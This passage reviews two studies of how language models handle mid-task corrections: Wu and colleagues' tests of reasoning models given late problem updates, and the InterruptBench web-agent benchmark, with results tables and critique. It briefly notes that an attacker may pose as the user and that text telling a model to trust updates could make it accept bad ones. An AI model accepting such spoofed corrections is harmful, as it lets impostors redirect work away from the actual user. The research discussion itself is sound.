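Wu and colleagues tested updates by altering each problem and then using the update to restore the original. One original problem gives a triangle with two sides of 8 units and a third side of whole-number length, and asks for the greatest possible perimeter, which is 8 + 8 + 15 = 31. The altered version has two sides of 10 units, requires the third side to be a prime number, and asks for the least possible perimeter, which is 10 + 10 + 2 = 22. The model receives the corrections partway through, so an answer of 22 shows that it didn't use them.

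GPT-5 drafted the changes, and the researchers checked them all and rewrote the poor ones. They also gave the models the altered problems without any update. The models almost never gave the original answer, so they weren't simply recalling it from their training data.

Accuracy fell by up to 60 percent when updates came late. Wu and colleagues attribute about 80 percent of the errors after updates at the 30 percent point to "self-doubt", in which the model generates text doubting the update and continues with the old version of the problem. This happened even though the models had initial instructions to expect updates. Self-doubt was more common in mathematics than in programming, and much less common in GPT-OSS than in the other models. The researchers used GPT-5 to classify these errors, and its labels matched their own in 88 percent of a sample of 50.

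The remedy was to surround the update with a short text, written as if by the model itself. The text stated that the update had been verified as coming from the user and that the reasoning now had to account for it. This eliminated the loss for the main models on GSM8K and MATH-500, but a considerable gap remained on AIME. Qwen3 remained fragile on programming tasks, and the smallest version tested, with 1.7 billion parameters, lost up to 75 percent of its accuracy even on easier problems. Sending the update as an ordinary user message, which is closer to what a person would do, worked slightly less well than the remedy but better than inserting the update without explanation.

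Every update in the study was correct and useful, so the study measured how often models accept good updates but not how often they accept bad ones. A model is sometimes right to question a user's correction, because people make mistakes and an attacker may pose as the user. Text that tells the model to trust the update could well make it accept more updates of both kinds.

When a model uses an update properly, it can save a lot of computation. With the remedy, GPT-OSS solved programming tasks about equally well regardless of when the update came, and its total reasoning never exceeded 110 percent of an ordinary run. Discarding a trace that was 90 percent complete and starting again would take about 190 percent. Under the earlier break-even rule, continuing at that point is worthwhile unless it is more than 80 percent likely to fail. The rule assumes that the supervisor recognises a failure,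 but a wrong answer to a hard problem may look correct.

### Changing a web agent's task

An agent that acts on websites may have to correct its actions as well as its reasoning, because it may already have filled in forms, changed settings or opened the wrong page. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) presents InterruptBench, a test built from 165 tasks on five kinds of site: a forum, a code-sharing site, a map, a shop, and the shop's management system.

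The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 rewrite each task as a flawed first request and a later message that corrects it, and reviewed the results by hand. Each message added a missing requirement, revised a wrong one, or retracted an unnecessary one. The researchers first let the agent carry out the flawed request to the end to count its actions. They then replayed the first 60 percent of those actions, sent the message, and let the agent continue.

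Zou and colleagues tested six language models, all released in 2025, in the same agent software. One is a large Qwen3 model, which appears under two different version names in the paper. The table shows the share of tasks each model completed, calculated from the paper's counts of successes and failures. The figure in brackets is the share it completed without receiving the message.

| Model | Requirement added | Revised | Retracted |
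|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% (13%) | 54% (2%) | 52% (30%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% (13%) | 41% (4%) | 39% (26%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% (8%) | 37% (5%) | 38% (18%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% (12%) | 26% (2%) | 30% (16%) |
| Qwen3 | 27% (8%) | 26% (1%) | 28% (20%) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% (8%) | 18% (2%) | 19% (13%) |

The figures in brackets are a lower bound. The agent works on the flawed request throughout but is graded against the corrected one, so it succeeds only when the flawed request happens to lead to the right result. An agent that ignored the message would be expected to score roughly the same.

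A comparison with this baseline shows that the agents used the messages, but not how much the interruption harmed them. Measuring the harm would require giving the same agent the correct request from the start. If Opus then completed 58 percent of the tasks, the interruption would have done almost no harm. If it completed 80 percent, the interruption would have reduced its successes by more than a quarter.

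The baseline also raises doubts about the test. Opus completed 30 percent of the retraction tasks without the message, even though Zou and colleagues required every message to be essential, meaning that leaving it out would change the correct answer. Either many of those messages weren't essential, or the automatic grading accepted some wrong results. The revision tasks are a better test because their baselines are close to zero.

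Zou and colleagues also tried sending the message at other times. Opus completed 47 percent of tasks when the message came after 20 percent of the actions and 57 percent when it came after 80 percent. They conclude that strong models can use their earlier progress, while weaker ones do worse when the message comes late. The evidence about the weaker models is unreliable because the published results for Haiku and DeepSeek are identical on every site at three of the four times, which looks like a copying error.

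In a further test, the agents received zero to three of the three messages they needed to complete the whole task correctly. Opus rose from 5 percent with no messages to 42 percent with all three. DeepSeek reached 21 percent with two and gained nothing from the third. Since each message supplied missing information, these results can't show whether frequent interruptions are disruptive in themselves.

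### How many more actions, and at what cost

Most agents that succeeded did so soon after the message. When the message added a requirement, Opus had completed about 50 percent of tasks within ten further actions and 55 percent within thirty. It therefore completed about one in ten of the tasks still unfinished after ten actions in the next twenty. Sonnet and Haiku completed about one in fourteen. A supervisor who has corrected an agent could check it after ten actions and consider restarting it with the full request, although the study doesn't show how often a restart would succeed.

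Added requirements hardly changed the number of actions, but they made the models write more. Haiku's output rose by 44 percent, from about 3,900 to 5,600 tokens per task, while Opus's rose by 8 percent. Much of Haiku's increase came from tasks it failed both with and without the message, where it wrote about 2,600 extra tokens. With revisions and retractions, several models used fewer actions than the baseline. Opus went from 16 to 12 after revisions.

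These figures, too, are measured against an agent working on the flawed request. An agent looking for a product that doesn't exist may search for a long time, and a correction then saves actions by ending the search. Zou and colleagues didn't measure how much work it takes to restart with the corrected request, which is the comparison a supervisor needs.

One example shows how an agent can accept a correction and still fail. The task was to compare walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. The agent had already entered a starting point in the city centre when the user asked it to start from Randyland, an art museum, instead. In the failed run, the agent acknowledged the change but left the old starting point in the form, so it reported times for the wrong route. In the successful run, it replaced the starting point and recalculated the route on the map. The supervisor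 could have caught the mistake by checking the form, but not by reading the agent's acknowledgement.
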